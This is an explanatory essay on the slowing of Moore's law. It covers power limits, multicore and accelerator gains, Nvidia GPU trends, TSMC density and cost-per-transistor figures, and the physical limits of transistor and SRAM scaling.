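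Within the normal range, a processor's frequency is roughly proportional to its voltage, so its power rises with about the cube of the voltage, as Atienza and colleagues note. A processor, or core, running at 80% of its full voltage and frequency uses 0.8³, or 51%, of its full power. Two such cores on one die use about as much power as one at full speed and can do 1.6 times the work, provided that the work divides evenly between them.

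Often it doesn't. Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up from n cores if a share p of the original running time can be divided among them:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If a program needs 100 minutes on one core, and 90 of those minutes can be divided among cores, ten cores finish it in 10 + 9 = 19 minutes, 5.3 times as fast. A hundred cores need 10.9 minutes, which is only 1.7 times as fast as ten cores. The program can't finish in less than 10 minutes, however many cores it uses. If 99 of the 100 minutes could be divided, a hundred cores would be 50 times as fast as one.

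Amdahl's law applies to a problem of fixed size. Users with more cores often take on a larger problem, and the part that can be divided among the cores usually grows faster than the rest. Neural networks benefit from this because most of their work is multiplying large matrices, which can be divided among many cores, and a larger network has larger matrices. Much office software and many web pages gain far less from extra cores.

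### Dark silicon

Multicore chips eventually reached the same power limit. If voltage, clock speed and cooling stay the same, each generation fits twice as many transistors into the same area but divides the energy per switch by only 1.4, so only about 71% of the chip can switch at full speed at once. The share falls to 51% after two generations and 26% after four. Engineers call the rest of the chip dark silicon.

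Chips have fared better than this calculation suggests, because voltages did fall slightly and designers learned to cut the clock or the power to idle parts. Some cores still have to sit idle or run slowly while others work. Danowitz and colleagues observed that by 2012, processor cores often reached their highest frequencies only when the other cores were idle.

When a chip can't run all its transistors at once, designers can use some of the area for memory, since only a small part of memory switches in any cycle. They can also add specialised circuits that each do one job efficiently and stay off the rest of the time. Thompson and Spanuth found in 2018 that general-purpose cores took up less than 20% of an iPhone chip's area, and that specialised circuits for tasks such as graphics, motion sensing and neural networks filled the remaining processing space.

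### Accelerators, matrix units and shorter numbers

A general-purpose core uses much of its energy for work other than arithmetic, such as fetching instructions, predicting which will come next and moving data. An accelerator spreads this overhead over many calculations. Thompson and Spanuth list four conditions under which it works well: the calculations can run in parallel, arrive in a regular order, need few memory accesses, and can be done with fewer digits of precision.

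An Intel server processor and Nvidia's P100, a data-centre GPU from 2016, illustrate the difference between general-purpose and specialised chips. The Intel chip ran 28 calculations in parallel at about 3 GHz, while the P100 ran 3,584 at 1.1 GHz, with nearly ten times the memory bandwidth. These counts overstate the GPU's advantage, because each of the Intel chip's 28 threads could operate on several numbers at once. The P100 took about 80 clock cycles to read from its nearest memory, against 5 to 12 for the Intel chip, so it suits programs whose data needs can be predicted well in advance. In Nvidia's own tests, speed-ups ranged from 5 times for a plasma simulation to more than 35 times for an image-recognition network.

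Google developed a more specialised chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), after calculating in 2013 that its neural networks would need twice its data-centre capacity if people used voice search for three minutes a day. It designed the first TPU in 15 months and estimated that the performance gain was equivalent to seven years of Moore's law.

In 2017 Nvidia added matrix units, which it calls Tensor Cores, to its GPUs. The first version multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices and added a third in every clock cycle. The multiplication takes 64 steps, each multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Doing these steps separately would require reading 128 numbers, but the unit reads 32 and uses each four times. Later versions handle larger matrices and reuse each number more often.

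Shorter numbers save silicon and energy. Computers store fractions as floating-point numbers, in formats named after their length in bits. FP64 is accurate to about sixteen decimal digits, FP32 to seven and FP16 to three. A multiplier for short numbers needs much less circuitry, and the numbers take up less memory and bandwidth. Each halving of the length usually doubles the peak speed of Nvidia's matrix units. Neural networks tolerate the rounding errors well, and AI developers have moved to shorter formats as new chips supported them, according to the AI hardware dataset of Epoch AI, a research organisation. The newest chips calculate with four-bit numbers, which can represent only sixteen different values. To cover a useful range, each small block of numbers shares a scale factor.

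### What software can recover

Faster hardware long made it reasonable to write slow programs. In the lecture slides *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, Leiserson (2018) calls performance "the currency of computing", which programmers trade for other things they want, such as compatibility or code that is easy to maintain.

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There’s plenty of room at the Top*, measured how much this can slow a program. They multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an 18-core machine. A simple program in Python, a popular and convenient language, took about seven hours. The same method in C, a language closer to the hardware, took nine minutes. Dividing the work among all the cores cut the time to 70 seconds, and reordering the work so that data stayed in fast memory cut it to 3.8 seconds. With instructions that operate on several numbers at once, the program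 finished in 0.41 seconds, more than 60,000 times as fast as the first version.

A factor of 60,000 is almost 16 doublings, or about 30 years of Moore's law at two years per doubling. But few programs can be sped up that much. Matrix multiplication is unusually regular, and most Python programmers already call a library that does it quickly. The final version also ran at about 40% of the machine's theoretical peak, so further work could make it at most two and a half times as fast on that machine. *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* describes future gains from software, algorithms and hardware design as "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic".

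### Faster and slower lanes

While general-purpose processors improved quickly, a specialised chip was a risky investment. According to a US government price index used by Thompson and Spanuth, processors' performance per dollar grew by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. General-purpose chips would take about six years to catch up with a chip ten times as fast at the earlier rate, and 30 years at the later one.

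Their model compares one specialised chip with a series of ever better general-purpose chips that cost the same in total. They assume that a specialised design costs $30 million to develop, that either kind of chip costs $50 to make, and that users replace a general-purpose chip every four years. At the old rate of improvement, a specialised chip ten times as fast paid off if its maker sold at least 167,000, while at the new rate 27,000 were enough.

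The change in the break-even volume is more credible than the numbers themselves. Spread over 27,000 chips, the development cost makes each specialised chip nearly twelve times as expensive as a general-purpose one. The model then assumes that the buyer uses it for about 46 years, as long as twelve general-purpose chips would last if used one after another.

Thompson and Spanuth expected the switch to specialised chips to reinforce itself. Users who switch no longer help to pay for better general-purpose chips, which then improve more slowly and lose more users. Some applications speed up on specialised chips, while the rest stay on general-purpose chips that improve slowly. Databases are hard to speed up because requests arrive unpredictably and often depend on each other. If an account holds $125 and two withdrawals of $100 arrive together, the bank can't safely process them in parallel.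 Climate modellers could use specialised hardware but are too few to pay for it. Cloud companies can help small groups of users by pooling their demand.

Events since 2018 support only part of the argument. Thompson and Spanuth thought that specialised chips would often use older manufacturing processes, and so would do little to finance new ones. But TSMC makes Nvidia's GPUs on customised versions of its advanced processes. Money spent on AI therefore helps pay for the factories that also make general-purpose processors.

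The split between lanes has also appeared within GPUs. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit arithmetic (FP64), and AI doesn't. The FP64 performance of Nvidia's best GPUs peaked in 2022 and has fallen since. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), AMD's best model of 2025 is 63 times as fast in FP64 as Nvidia's B300 of the same year. Scientists can still buy fast FP64 hardware, but the most popular AI chips no longer provide it.

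### How fast GPUs have improved

Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted exponential trends to 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025, and separately to the best GPU of each year.

| Quantity | Doubling time in years, all GPUs | Best GPU of each year |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 performance | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| FP32 performance | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| FP64 performance, GPUs with many FP64 units | 2.05 | 2.0 |
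| FP64 performance, GPUs with few | 3.79 | not measured |
| Memory capacity | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Launch price | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Rated power | 15 | 8.5 |

These are theoretical peaks, and real programs usually fall short of them, partly because memory bandwidth has grown more slowly than arithmetic performance. Across all the GPUs, FP16 performance per unit of memory bandwidth grew by 32.5% a year, doubling every two and a half years. A program therefore has to do more and more arithmetic with each number it fetches, or the arithmetic units sit idle.

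Part of the growth in the two fastest trends, FP16 and FP32, also comes from switching to shorter number formats. Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so the FP16 series starts with FP32 figures and gets a one-time boost when it switches to FP16. From 2020, the FP32 series includes Nvidia's TF32 format, which has the range of FP32 but only the precision of FP16. The FP64 trend, the slowest of the three, is less affected by such changes.

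For the best GPUs, FP16 performance per watt doubled every 1.57 years, the same as Koomey's original figure. The match is a coincidence, but the rate shows that specialisation made up for the loss of Dennard scaling in FP16 arithmetic.

Performance per dollar grew more slowly than performance because prices rose. In FP16, it increased by 41% a year across all the GPUs, doubling every two years. Epoch AI measured the performance per dollar that buyers got by dividing the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the inflation-adjusted amount spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, the fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years).

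That trend depends largely on a single change of chip generation. Performance per dollar grew at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Growth calculated from only the first and last quarters is about 40% a year. Prices also include the seller's profit, so a change in Nvidia's margin would shift the trend even if the chips cost the same to make.

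### Separating the sources of the gains

Nvidia's own measure of progress, often called Huang's law after its chief executive Jensen Huang, shows a thousandfold gain in eight years, from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 chip of 2016 to 20,000 trillion on the B200 of 2024. The P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers (FP16), while the B200 figure is for four-bit numbers and relies on sparsity, a feature that doubles peak speed by skipping zeros if at least two of every four numbers are zero.

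Dividing 20,000 by four to adjust for the shorter numbers and by two for sparsity leaves 2,500 trillion operations, about 132 times the P100's figure. According to Nvidia's specifications, the P100 has 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres, and the B200 has 208 billion on two dies that together cover roughly 1,600 square millimetres. The transistor count therefore rose 13.6-fold, and the arithmetic per transistor rose nearly tenfold.

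| Source of the gain, 2016 to 2024 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers (16 bits to 4) | 4 | 2.0 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 1.0 |
| More silicon | about 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Denser transistors | about 5.2 | 2.4 |
| More arithmetic per transistor | about 10 | 3.3 |
| All together | about 1,050 | 10 |

The table has no separate row for power because every other gain uses it. The P100 is rated at 300 watts and the B200 at about 1,000, an increase of about 3.3 times. The 132-fold gain at equal precision therefore combines 3.3 times the power with about 40 times the performance per watt.

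Shorter numbers have the clearest limit. Designers can halve a four-bit number only twice before reaching a single bit, and each halving reduces accuracy. Some of the gain from shorter numbers may still be counted in measures meant to exclude it. Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits, so halving the length and doubling the speed leaves the score unchanged. But by Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures, the B300 is 3.1 times as fast with four bits as with eight, so its four-bit score is more than 50% higher than its eight-bit score.

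Sparsity helps only if the data contain enough zeros in the right pattern. Most of the gain in arithmetic per transistor probably came from matrix units, which designers can introduce only once. Designers can enlarge these units and give them area from FP64 circuits, but the B300 has little FP64 hardware left to remove. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends will continue at their past rates. They describe shorter number formats and multi-die GPUs as short-term solutions whose returns may soon diminish.

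Chipmakers can keep adding silicon and power, but each addition costs money. The B200's dies are already about as large as a lithography machine can print, so further growth requires more dies and more electricity and cooling to run them. Buyers have accepted the added cost so far. Adjusted for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance by Epoch AI's measure.

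Denser transistors can also bring further gains, for as long as chipmakers can keep shrinking or stacking them. But unless voltage falls, each doubling of density raises the power a fully active chip uses at the same clock speed by about 40%.

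## How far density and cost per transistor have slowed by 2026

Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors. Doubling that number every two years until 2025 takes 27 doublings:

2,300 × 2^27 ≈ 309 billion

Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, still the company's largest in 2025, have 208 billion transistors, about two-thirds of the target. Apple's M3 Ultra, the largest consumer processor in Surf Wiki's copy of a Wikipedia list, has 184 billion. But both products join two dies in one package, and a single Blackwell die has 104 billion transistors, a third of the target. Cerebras's Wafer Scale Engine 2, a processor that takes up most of a wafer, has 2.6 trillion transistors, more than eight times the target, but they are spread over 84 separately exposed fields with about 31 billion each.

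Counting transistors per package rather than per die hardly changes the average doubling time over 54 years. Blackwell's 208 billion transistors per package give 2.04 years, and its 104 billion per die give 2.12. The choice matters far more for recent progress. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion transistors on one die. Blackwell, released two years later, has 2.6 times as many per package, a doubling every 17 months, but only 1.3 times as many per die, a doubling every 5.3 years. The count per die had little room to grow because the H100 and Blackwell dies are both close to the largest size a lithography machine can print, and TSMC makes both on versions of its "5 nm" generation.

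Moore's 1965 argument was about a single die, because the savings came from making more components in the same manufacturing steps. A second die uses its own share of a wafer and costs about as much as the first. Counting both as one chip fairly measures how large the system has become, but not how well chipmakers are shrinking transistors.

### Trends across many processors

A few record chips are weak evidence of a trend. Jonathan Koomey and a group at MIT led by Neil Thompson have merged their collections of processor data, and MIT released the combined database on November 17, 2026 (Koomey, 2026, *MIT processor database just released*). It covers CPUs, the general-purpose processors in most computers, and GPUs. A month earlier, *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) presented some first results and concluded that Moore's law is "definitely slowing".

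Koomey's graph shows the geometric mean of CPU transistor counts for each year from 1975 to 2025, with a least-squares line fitted to the whole period and a second line that doubles every two years. The result is so far available as a graph, and an article on the project is still in peer review.

A geometric mean describes a typical CPU, not the largest, so it can lag if manufacturers release more small, cheap models. If a single line through fifty years rises more slowly than the two-year line, progress was slower than Moore's law on average over that period. Only a bend in the yearly means would show that progress is slowing down. The graph also leaves out GPUs, which have grown fastest in recent years.

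*Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026), an automated analysis of Wikipedia's list, found no clear slowdown. Transistor counts across the 247 processors doubled every 2.12 years from 1970 to 2026. The doubling time rose from 2.08 years before 2009 to 2.44 years after, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that nothing has changed, because the 95% confidence interval for the later period, 1.96 to 3.24 years, is consistent with anything from no slowdown to a severe one. The list also mixes phone chips, GPUs and packages with several dies.

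### TSMC's steps from N5 to A13

Measuring transistor density avoids the question of what counts as one chip. Density historically grew a little more slowly than transistor count. According to the economist Kenneth Flamm, a new process node arrived about every three years from the 1970s to the mid-1990s, and each one roughly doubled density. Samuel Moore's estimate for the whole period since 1971 works out to a doubling every two and a half years, so a fair standard for density is a doubling every two to three years.

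TSMC's nodes have fallen well short of that since 2020. In the table, N5 is TSMC's "5 nm" process, N3E is the second version of its "3 nm" process, and N2 is its "2 nm" process. A "mixed chip" is TSMC's hypothetical design that combines logic, SRAM and analog circuits.

| Step | Volume production | Density gain | Measured on | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 to N5 | 2018 to 2020 | 1.8 | logic | 2.4 years |
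| N5 to N3E | 2020 to late 2023 | 1.39 to 1.56 | logic cells | 5.5 to 7.4 years |
| N3E to N2 | late 2023 to late 2025 | 1.15 | mixed chip | 10 years |
| N2 to A14 | late 2025 to 2028 | 1.2 | mixed chip | 11 years |
| A14 to A13 | 2028 to 2029 | 1.06 | logic | 12 years |

The figures for N3E are Scotten Jones's, and the others are TSMC's own. The dates for A14 and A13 are plans. For A14, the calculation is

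3 years × ln 2 / ln 1.2 = 3 × 0.693 / 0.182 ≈ 11.4 years

This assumes that production starts at the end of 2028. If it starts in the middle of that year, the doubling time is 9.5 years. For logic alone, TSMC promises a 1.23-fold gain in density, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* (2026). That gain implies a doubling time of 10 years for the later date and 8.4 years for the earlier one. The exact result depends on details that TSMC has not settled, but even 8.4 years is nearly three times the longest doubling time in the historical range.

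Transistor density roughly doubles in the eight years from TSMC's N5 process in 2020 to its A14 process in 2028. Customers may see a smaller gain because TSMC calculates its figures for reference designs. SRAM has almost stopped shrinking, so a chip with a lot of it gains less than one that is mostly logic.

Chen, in *Declining density scaling trend for TSMC nodes*, plotted density gains from N16 onwards and found that they first fell short of a doubling between N7 and N5. Wire spacing helps explain this. By Chen's figures, the tightest metal pitch shrank from 40 nm at N7 to 28 nm at N5, the traditional factor of 0.7, but then only to 23 nm at N3E, a factor of 0.82. A chip designer in the same discussion thought that N2 keeps nearly the same gate and metal pitches as N3 and mainly replaces the FinFETs with nanosheets. In the designer's layouts, much of N3's density gain came from a cell library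 that alternates short and tall rows of logic cells. TSMC calls this kind of work design-technology co-optimization, meaning that engineers adapt the circuit layout and the process to each other.

A13 is a simpler improvement in which TSMC prints A14 designs at 97% of their original length and width, reducing the area to 0.97², or 94%. Customers can keep their designs almost unchanged, which saves them a lot of engineering work. TSMC's earlier shrinks usually saved more area, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) points out.

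TSMC now also releases more versions of each process, so the gain from one name to the next means little unless it is divided by the time between them. The company plans a new process every year for phones and other consumer devices, and one every two years for data centres. The consumer line includes N2U, due in 2028, which makes logic only 2% to 3% denser than N2P, an improved N2. The data-centre line starts with A16, which moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer and makes a mixed chip 7% to 10% denser than N2P. TSMC now expects volume production of A16 in 2027, a year later than planned. It says the process will be ready in 2026 but the timing of production depends on customers. A16's successor, A12, is due in 2029. *The Shift to System-Level AI Drives Next-Generation Silicon* (Rajendiran, 2026) gives the same year.

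Progress at TSMC's rivals is also uneven. Intel advertises up to 1.3 times the density for its 18A process compared with its previous process, Intel 3. Samsung announced that its first "2 nm" process would reduce chip area by only 5% compared with its second "3 nm" process. Each company compares its new process with its own previous one, so these figures do not show whose transistors are densest. The density of Intel's processors has grown in waves, rising at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly at all for three or more, so a few slow years would be weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. TSMC's slowdown is stronger evidence because it already covers several generations and, by the company's own plans, will last until 2029.

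### What a transistor costs

Cost per transistor can stop falling even while density rises:

cost per transistor = wafer cost / (working dies per wafer × transistors per die)

In the years before the 20 nm generation, the cost of a wafer rose by about 20% per generation, according to New Electronics' *The economics of chip manufacture on advanced technologies*. If density doubled and yield stayed the same, the cost per transistor fell to 0.6 of its previous value (1.2 / 2). TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* puts the decline in cost per transistor in that era at 20% to 30% a year.

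Many writers date the end of this decline to the 28 nm node, which reached mass production around 2011. Most versions of the claim go back to Handel Jones's consulting firm, International Business Strategies (IBS). (He is not the Scotten Jones of the density figures.) IBS expected a 20 nm wafer to cost 70% more than a 28 nm one. With twice the density and the same yield, each transistor would still have been 15% cheaper, since 1.7 / 2 = 0.85. The cost could rise only if the yield fell too. If it dropped from 80% to 65%, the cost per transistor would be 0.85 × 80 / 65 = 1.05 times the old one.

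Handel Jones considered yield the deciding factor in cost per transistor. In *Handel Jones*, the forum user witeken quotes an article in which Jones explained that density was rising faster than wafer cost, but that misaligned layers and other problems ruined more chips as features shrank. Jones wrote that the cost could still fall if yield stayed constant. Chipmakers guard their yield figures closely, so outsiders can hardly check the number his estimate depends on.

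The estimates also changed. In *FinFETs Not the Best Silicon Road*, Jones (2014) predicted that the cost per gate would be higher at 20 nm and 16/14 nm than at 28 nm. McLellan's *Handel Jones Predicts Process Roadmap Slips* reported that Jones considered the cost at 10 nm "prohibitive". But in *10nm Chips Promise Lower Costs*, Jones (2015) expected 10 nm to offer one more opportunity for large savings. A later IBS estimate put the cost at roughly the same level from 28 nm to 7 nm.

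Much of the apparent agreement that cost scaling stalled at 28 nm comes from people citing the same data. *Is the cost reduction associated with IC scaling over?* (Or-Bach, 2012) and *The Transistor Cliff* (Constantin) both rely on an IBS chart. Or-Bach runs a company that develops stacked chips, an alternative to shrinking transistors. Milind Shah of Google gave the claim more weight at a conference in 2023. Or-Bach quotes Shah's statement that cost scaling "stalled at 28 nm and remains flat gen over gen". Shah was comparing this with the old pattern, in which each generation cut the cost per transistor to 0.7 times the previous one. *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that the same presentation showed the cost had risen since 2012.

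Some evidence suggests that cost per transistor did not stop falling completely at 28 nm. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, an analyst's note, found that it was nearly flat but still fell slightly from one leading node to the next through N3E, and began to rise only with N2 and A16. Comparisons made when a node is new also tend to exaggerate its cost. Yields usually improve with practice, and a wafer becomes much cheaper to make once the factory has written off its machines, though by then the node is no longer the newest.

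The safest reading is that cost per transistor stopped falling rapidly around 28 nm and has changed little since. Even a flat cost is a large change from the earlier decline of 20% to 30% a year, which would have made a transistor 9 to 35 times cheaper over ten years.

### Inflation and rising wafer costs

In *Moore's Law broken?*, G. Dan Hutcheson, a TechInsights analyst who had defended Moore's law for over forty years, makes a separate argument for its end. He starts from an inflation rate of 4% a year, or 8.2% over two years. If density rises by only 7% in that time, the cost per transistor has to rise. That 7% is also the lower end of the density gain TSMC gives for the step from N2P to A16.

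The arithmetic is right, but the effect is small. If wafer costs rise with inflation, the cost of a transistor rises by about 1% (1.082 / 1.07 = 1.01). Since other prices have risen by 8.2%, the transistor is still about 7% cheaper in real terms. General inflation therefore can't end the decline in real costs, which would require wafer costs to rise faster than other prices.

Hutcheson (2025) argues in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* that cost per transistor is rising, because wafer cost per unit of area is growing faster than density as processes become more complex. This is the stronger argument, and TSMC's small gains in density make it plausible. With the same yield, transistors on a mixed chip become more expensive if an A14 wafer costs over 20% more than an N2 wafer. The margin for A16 over N2P is 7% to 10%, and A16 needs extra steps to build the power wiring on the back.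 In the 1990s, when density still doubled with each generation, Moore thought the law would fail if cost per area rose by more than 30%, a larger margin than either of these nodes has.

Customers still want the new processes because they offer lower power use as well as higher density. A14 should use 25% to 30% less power than N2 at the same speed, which is valuable to a data centre that can't get more electricity. According to Hutcheson, high-performance computing, mostly for AI, brought in 57% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2025. TSMC expects its capacity for N2 and A16 to grow by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, even though their transistors may cost more than N3E's.

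### Rock's law

The factory accounts for much of the cost of a wafer. Rock's law, named after Arthur Rock, an early investor in Intel, holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. In 2015 Samsung was planning a plant for about $14 billion. At that rate, a plant would have cost $56 billion by 2023, but the Stanford Emerging Technology Review put the cost of a state-of-the-art facility at up to $20 billion. Those two figures imply a doubling time closer to 15 years.

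This comparison is rough because factories differ in size, so the cost per wafer of capacity is more informative. Jones (2012) put it at $1 billion for every 10,000 wafers a month. At full output, such a plant makes 600,000 wafers in five years. Writing off the investment over that period adds about $1,700 to the cost of each wafer, or $3,300 if the plant runs at half capacity.

A chipmaker can therefore afford a new node only if it is confident of selling enough wafers. Strong demand, such as the current demand for AI chips, keeps the factories full and the cost per transistor down. If demand fell, that cost would rise even with the same technology.

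### "Dead" and "alive"

People who call Moore's law dead are mostly talking about cost. *AI investors face post-Moore's Law reality* (2025) recounts that Nvidia's Jensen Huang did so in 2022 while defending higher prices for the company's chips. The argument suited Nvidia, since customers who no longer expect cheaper transistors are more likely to accept expensive GPUs. But Mark Horowitz of Stanford University, who doesn't sell GPUs, also told investors in 2025 that the law was "basically over". He stressed that falling costs had been the economic force behind the industry. Hutcheson also thinks the law has ended only for cost, and he expects smaller transistors to keep making chips more valuable.

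Chipmakers who say Moore's law is alive usually mean density or the number of transistors in a product. Intel (2023) presented stacked transistors, which would increase density without making the transistors themselves smaller, and said they "will extend Moore's Law". In 2026, TSMC's Kevin Zhang praised the company's researchers for continuing to "drive the technology scaling", meaning density, speed and power, with its existing lithography machines. Both companies need customers to believe that the next process will be worth paying for. Even so, Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, conceded in 2023 that the doubling now took closer to three years.

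Intel's best-known target is a trillion transistors per package by 2030. Reaching it from Blackwell's 208 billion in 2024 would require doubling the count every 2.6 years. Doubling every two years from 2,300 transistors in 1971 would give 1.7 trillion in 2030.

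## How small a transistor or a memory cell can be

Gates have shrunk much less than process names suggest, because a transistor with a very short gate leaks too much current when it is off. Engineers had to change the transistor's shape and materials to shorten gates at all.

### Why a gate loses control of a short channel

Ideally, the gate voltage alone sets the height of the energy barrier that keeps the source's electrons out of the channel. But the drain voltage also creates an electric field that extends into the channel. In a long channel, this field fades before it gets near the source, but in a short one it reaches the barrier and lowers it, so more electrons cross. This is drain-induced barrier lowering, one of several short-channel effects. Another is that the gate voltage must fall by more than the ideal 60 mV to cut the leakage tenfold.

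The drain's field reaches less far if the whole channel lies close to the gate. A common approximation for its reach, λ, is

λ = √(r × t × d / n)

Here t is the thickness of the channel, d the thickness of the gate insulator, and n the number of sides from which the gate acts. The ratio r compares how strongly the channel and the insulator respond to an electric field, and is 3 for silicon and silicon dioxide. As a rule of thumb, the gate has to be about five times as long as λ. With an insulator 1 nm thick, typical dimensions give these results:

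| Transistor | Channel thickness | Sides | λ | Gate length needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar | 20 nm | 1 | 7.7 nm | 39 nm |
| FinFET | 8 nm | 2 | 3.5 nm | 17 nm |
| Nanosheet | 5 nm | 2 | 2.7 nm | 14 nm |

A FinFET's gate also covers the top of the fin, and a nanosheet's gate also covers the sheet's two edges, but these surfaces are narrow and add little. The last two results are close to the industry's targets of 16 nm and 14 nm for the "3 nm" and "2.1 nm" generations.

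In a planar transistor, current can leak through silicon deep below the gate. The FinFET removes most of this path because no part of the fin is far from a gate surface. Some current can still leak through the base of the fin, where it joins the wafer. In a nanosheet transistor, the gate closes off that path as well. Factories grow the sheets as layers instead of etching them like fins, so they can control the thickness better. They also stack several sheets to carry more current. Intel (2026) lists better gate control and lower leakage among the benefits of RibbonFET, its nanosheet transistor.

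Thinner sheets would allow still shorter gates, but silicon conducts poorly when it is very thin because electrons scatter off its surfaces. According to Xi and colleagues, gates much shorter than 10 nm require silicon less than 3 nm thick, where this becomes a severe problem.

### Tunnelling through the channel and the insulator

Even if the gate controls the barrier perfectly, some electrons pass through it without having the energy to go over it. The probability of this quantum tunnelling is roughly

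T ≈ exp(−2L√(2mφ)/ħ)

where L is the length of the barrier, φ its height above the electron's energy, and ħ the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The effective mass m describes how readily an electron accelerates inside the crystal. Take m as 0.2 times the mass of a free electron and φ as 0.3 electronvolts (eV), which are plausible values for silicon. The exponent then grows by 2.5 for every nanometre of length.

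| Barrier length | Tunnelling probability |
|---|---|
| 10 nm | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 5 nm | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 nm | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |

At room temperature, about one electron in 100,000 has enough thermal energy to go over a barrier of 0.3 eV. Compared with this thermal leakage, tunnelling is negligible when the barrier is 10 nm long, about 40% as large at 5 nm, and more than 50 times as large at 3 nm. Raising the barrier helps little at 3 nm, because doubling it to 0.6 eV would reduce tunnelling only about 20-fold, while reducing thermal leakage about 100,000-fold.

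This estimate agrees with *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025), a review that says direct tunnelling from source to drain begins at channel lengths below 5 nm. Mehrotra, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Engineering Nanowire n-MOSFETs at Lg < 8 nm*, found that this tunnelling starts to limit performance at gate lengths below 8 nm. One reason it can begin at longer lengths is that a real barrier is not rectangular and, as *Fundamental constraints for the length of the MOSFET conduction channel* (2020) shows, the drain voltage makes it much shorter than the channel.

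Heavier electrons tunnel less. In the formula, doubling m reduces tunnelling through 5 nm by a factor of about 180. Mehrotra and colleagues simulated silicon and indium arsenide nanowires in which strain or a different crystal orientation raised the effective mass. Heavier electrons are slower, which normally reduces the current, but in the simulations a higher mass could increase the on current in such short transistors.

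Electrons also tunnel through the insulator under the gate. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* cites an estimate from 2000 that a practical silicon dioxide layer has to be at least 1.3 nm thick, with 0.7 nm needed for an ideal layer and another 0.6 nm to allow for surface roughness. The switch to hafnium oxide got around this limit. Relative permittivity, written κ, measures how much a material raises the capacitance between two plates. It is 3.9 for silicon dioxide and about 20 for hafnium oxide, so 2 nm of hafnium oxide gives the gate as much control over the channel as 0.4 nm of silicon dioxide. Hafnium oxide is a lower barrier to electrons, but the extra thickness more than makes up for that.

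Chipmakers can't make a similar substitution for the channel. They can't lengthen it to stop tunnelling, because its length is what they want to reduce.

### A few atoms more or less

Chipmakers used to set a transistor's threshold voltage by adding dopants, atoms of another element such as boron, to the channel. At a typical concentration of 10¹⁸ atoms per cubic centimetre, a channel 100 nm long, 100 nm wide and 30 nm deep contains about 300 of them. Because the dopants are placed randomly, that number varies by about 17, or 6%, from one transistor to the next. A channel measuring 10 by 20 by 5 nm contains one dopant on average, but 37% of such channels would have none and 26% would have two or more.

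*A Compact Model of Silicon-Based Nanowire Field Effect Transistor* (2014) reports voltage variations of 20 to 30 mV from this cause. A 60 mV shift changes the leakage of an ideal transistor tenfold, so a 30 mV shift changes it about threefold. Chipmakers therefore stopped doping the channels of very short transistors and set the threshold mainly by choosing the gate metal.

The threshold voltage of an undoped channel still depends on the channel's thickness. An electron confined to a thin layer has a minimum energy of h²/(8mt²), which adds to the threshold voltage. Here h is Planck's constant, t is the thickness, and m is the electron's effective mass, about 0.92 electron masses for motion across a silicon sheet. By this formula, removing one layer of atoms (0.14 nm) raises the threshold by about 1 mV if the sheet is 5 nm thick, 4 mV at 3 nm and 15 mV at 2 nm. The sensitivity grows roughly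 with the inverse cube of the thickness, so the thin channels that suppress short-channel effects also need much more precise manufacturing.

### SRAM: billions of matched pairs

Variation between transistors harms SRAM more than logic. An SRAM cell stores its bit in two inverters, circuits that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Each inverter's output feeds the other's input, so the pair holds its state. Two more transistors connect the pair to the wires for reading and writing. Reading disturbs the pair slightly, and if one inverter is much weaker than the other, the bit can flip. *The Future of Memory* (Dayo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) identifies this need for matching as the main obstacle to smaller cells. Logic tolerates more variation because each stage restores its signal to a full 0 or 1.

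The requirement is strict because a memory has so many cells. Suppose a cell fails if its transistors differ by more than 150 mV in the harmful direction, and the difference varies with a standard deviation of 25 mV. About one cell in a billion then fails. A 50-megabyte memory has about 420 million cells, so most such memories would have no bad cell. By Pelgrom's law, the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the transistor's area. Halving the area raises the standard deviation to 35 mV, and about 4,600 cells fail. Spare cells and error correction can compensate for some of these failures, but they also take up space.

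Layout also favoured logic. Designers made logic cells smaller by using fewer fins per transistor, but the densest SRAM cells already had only one.

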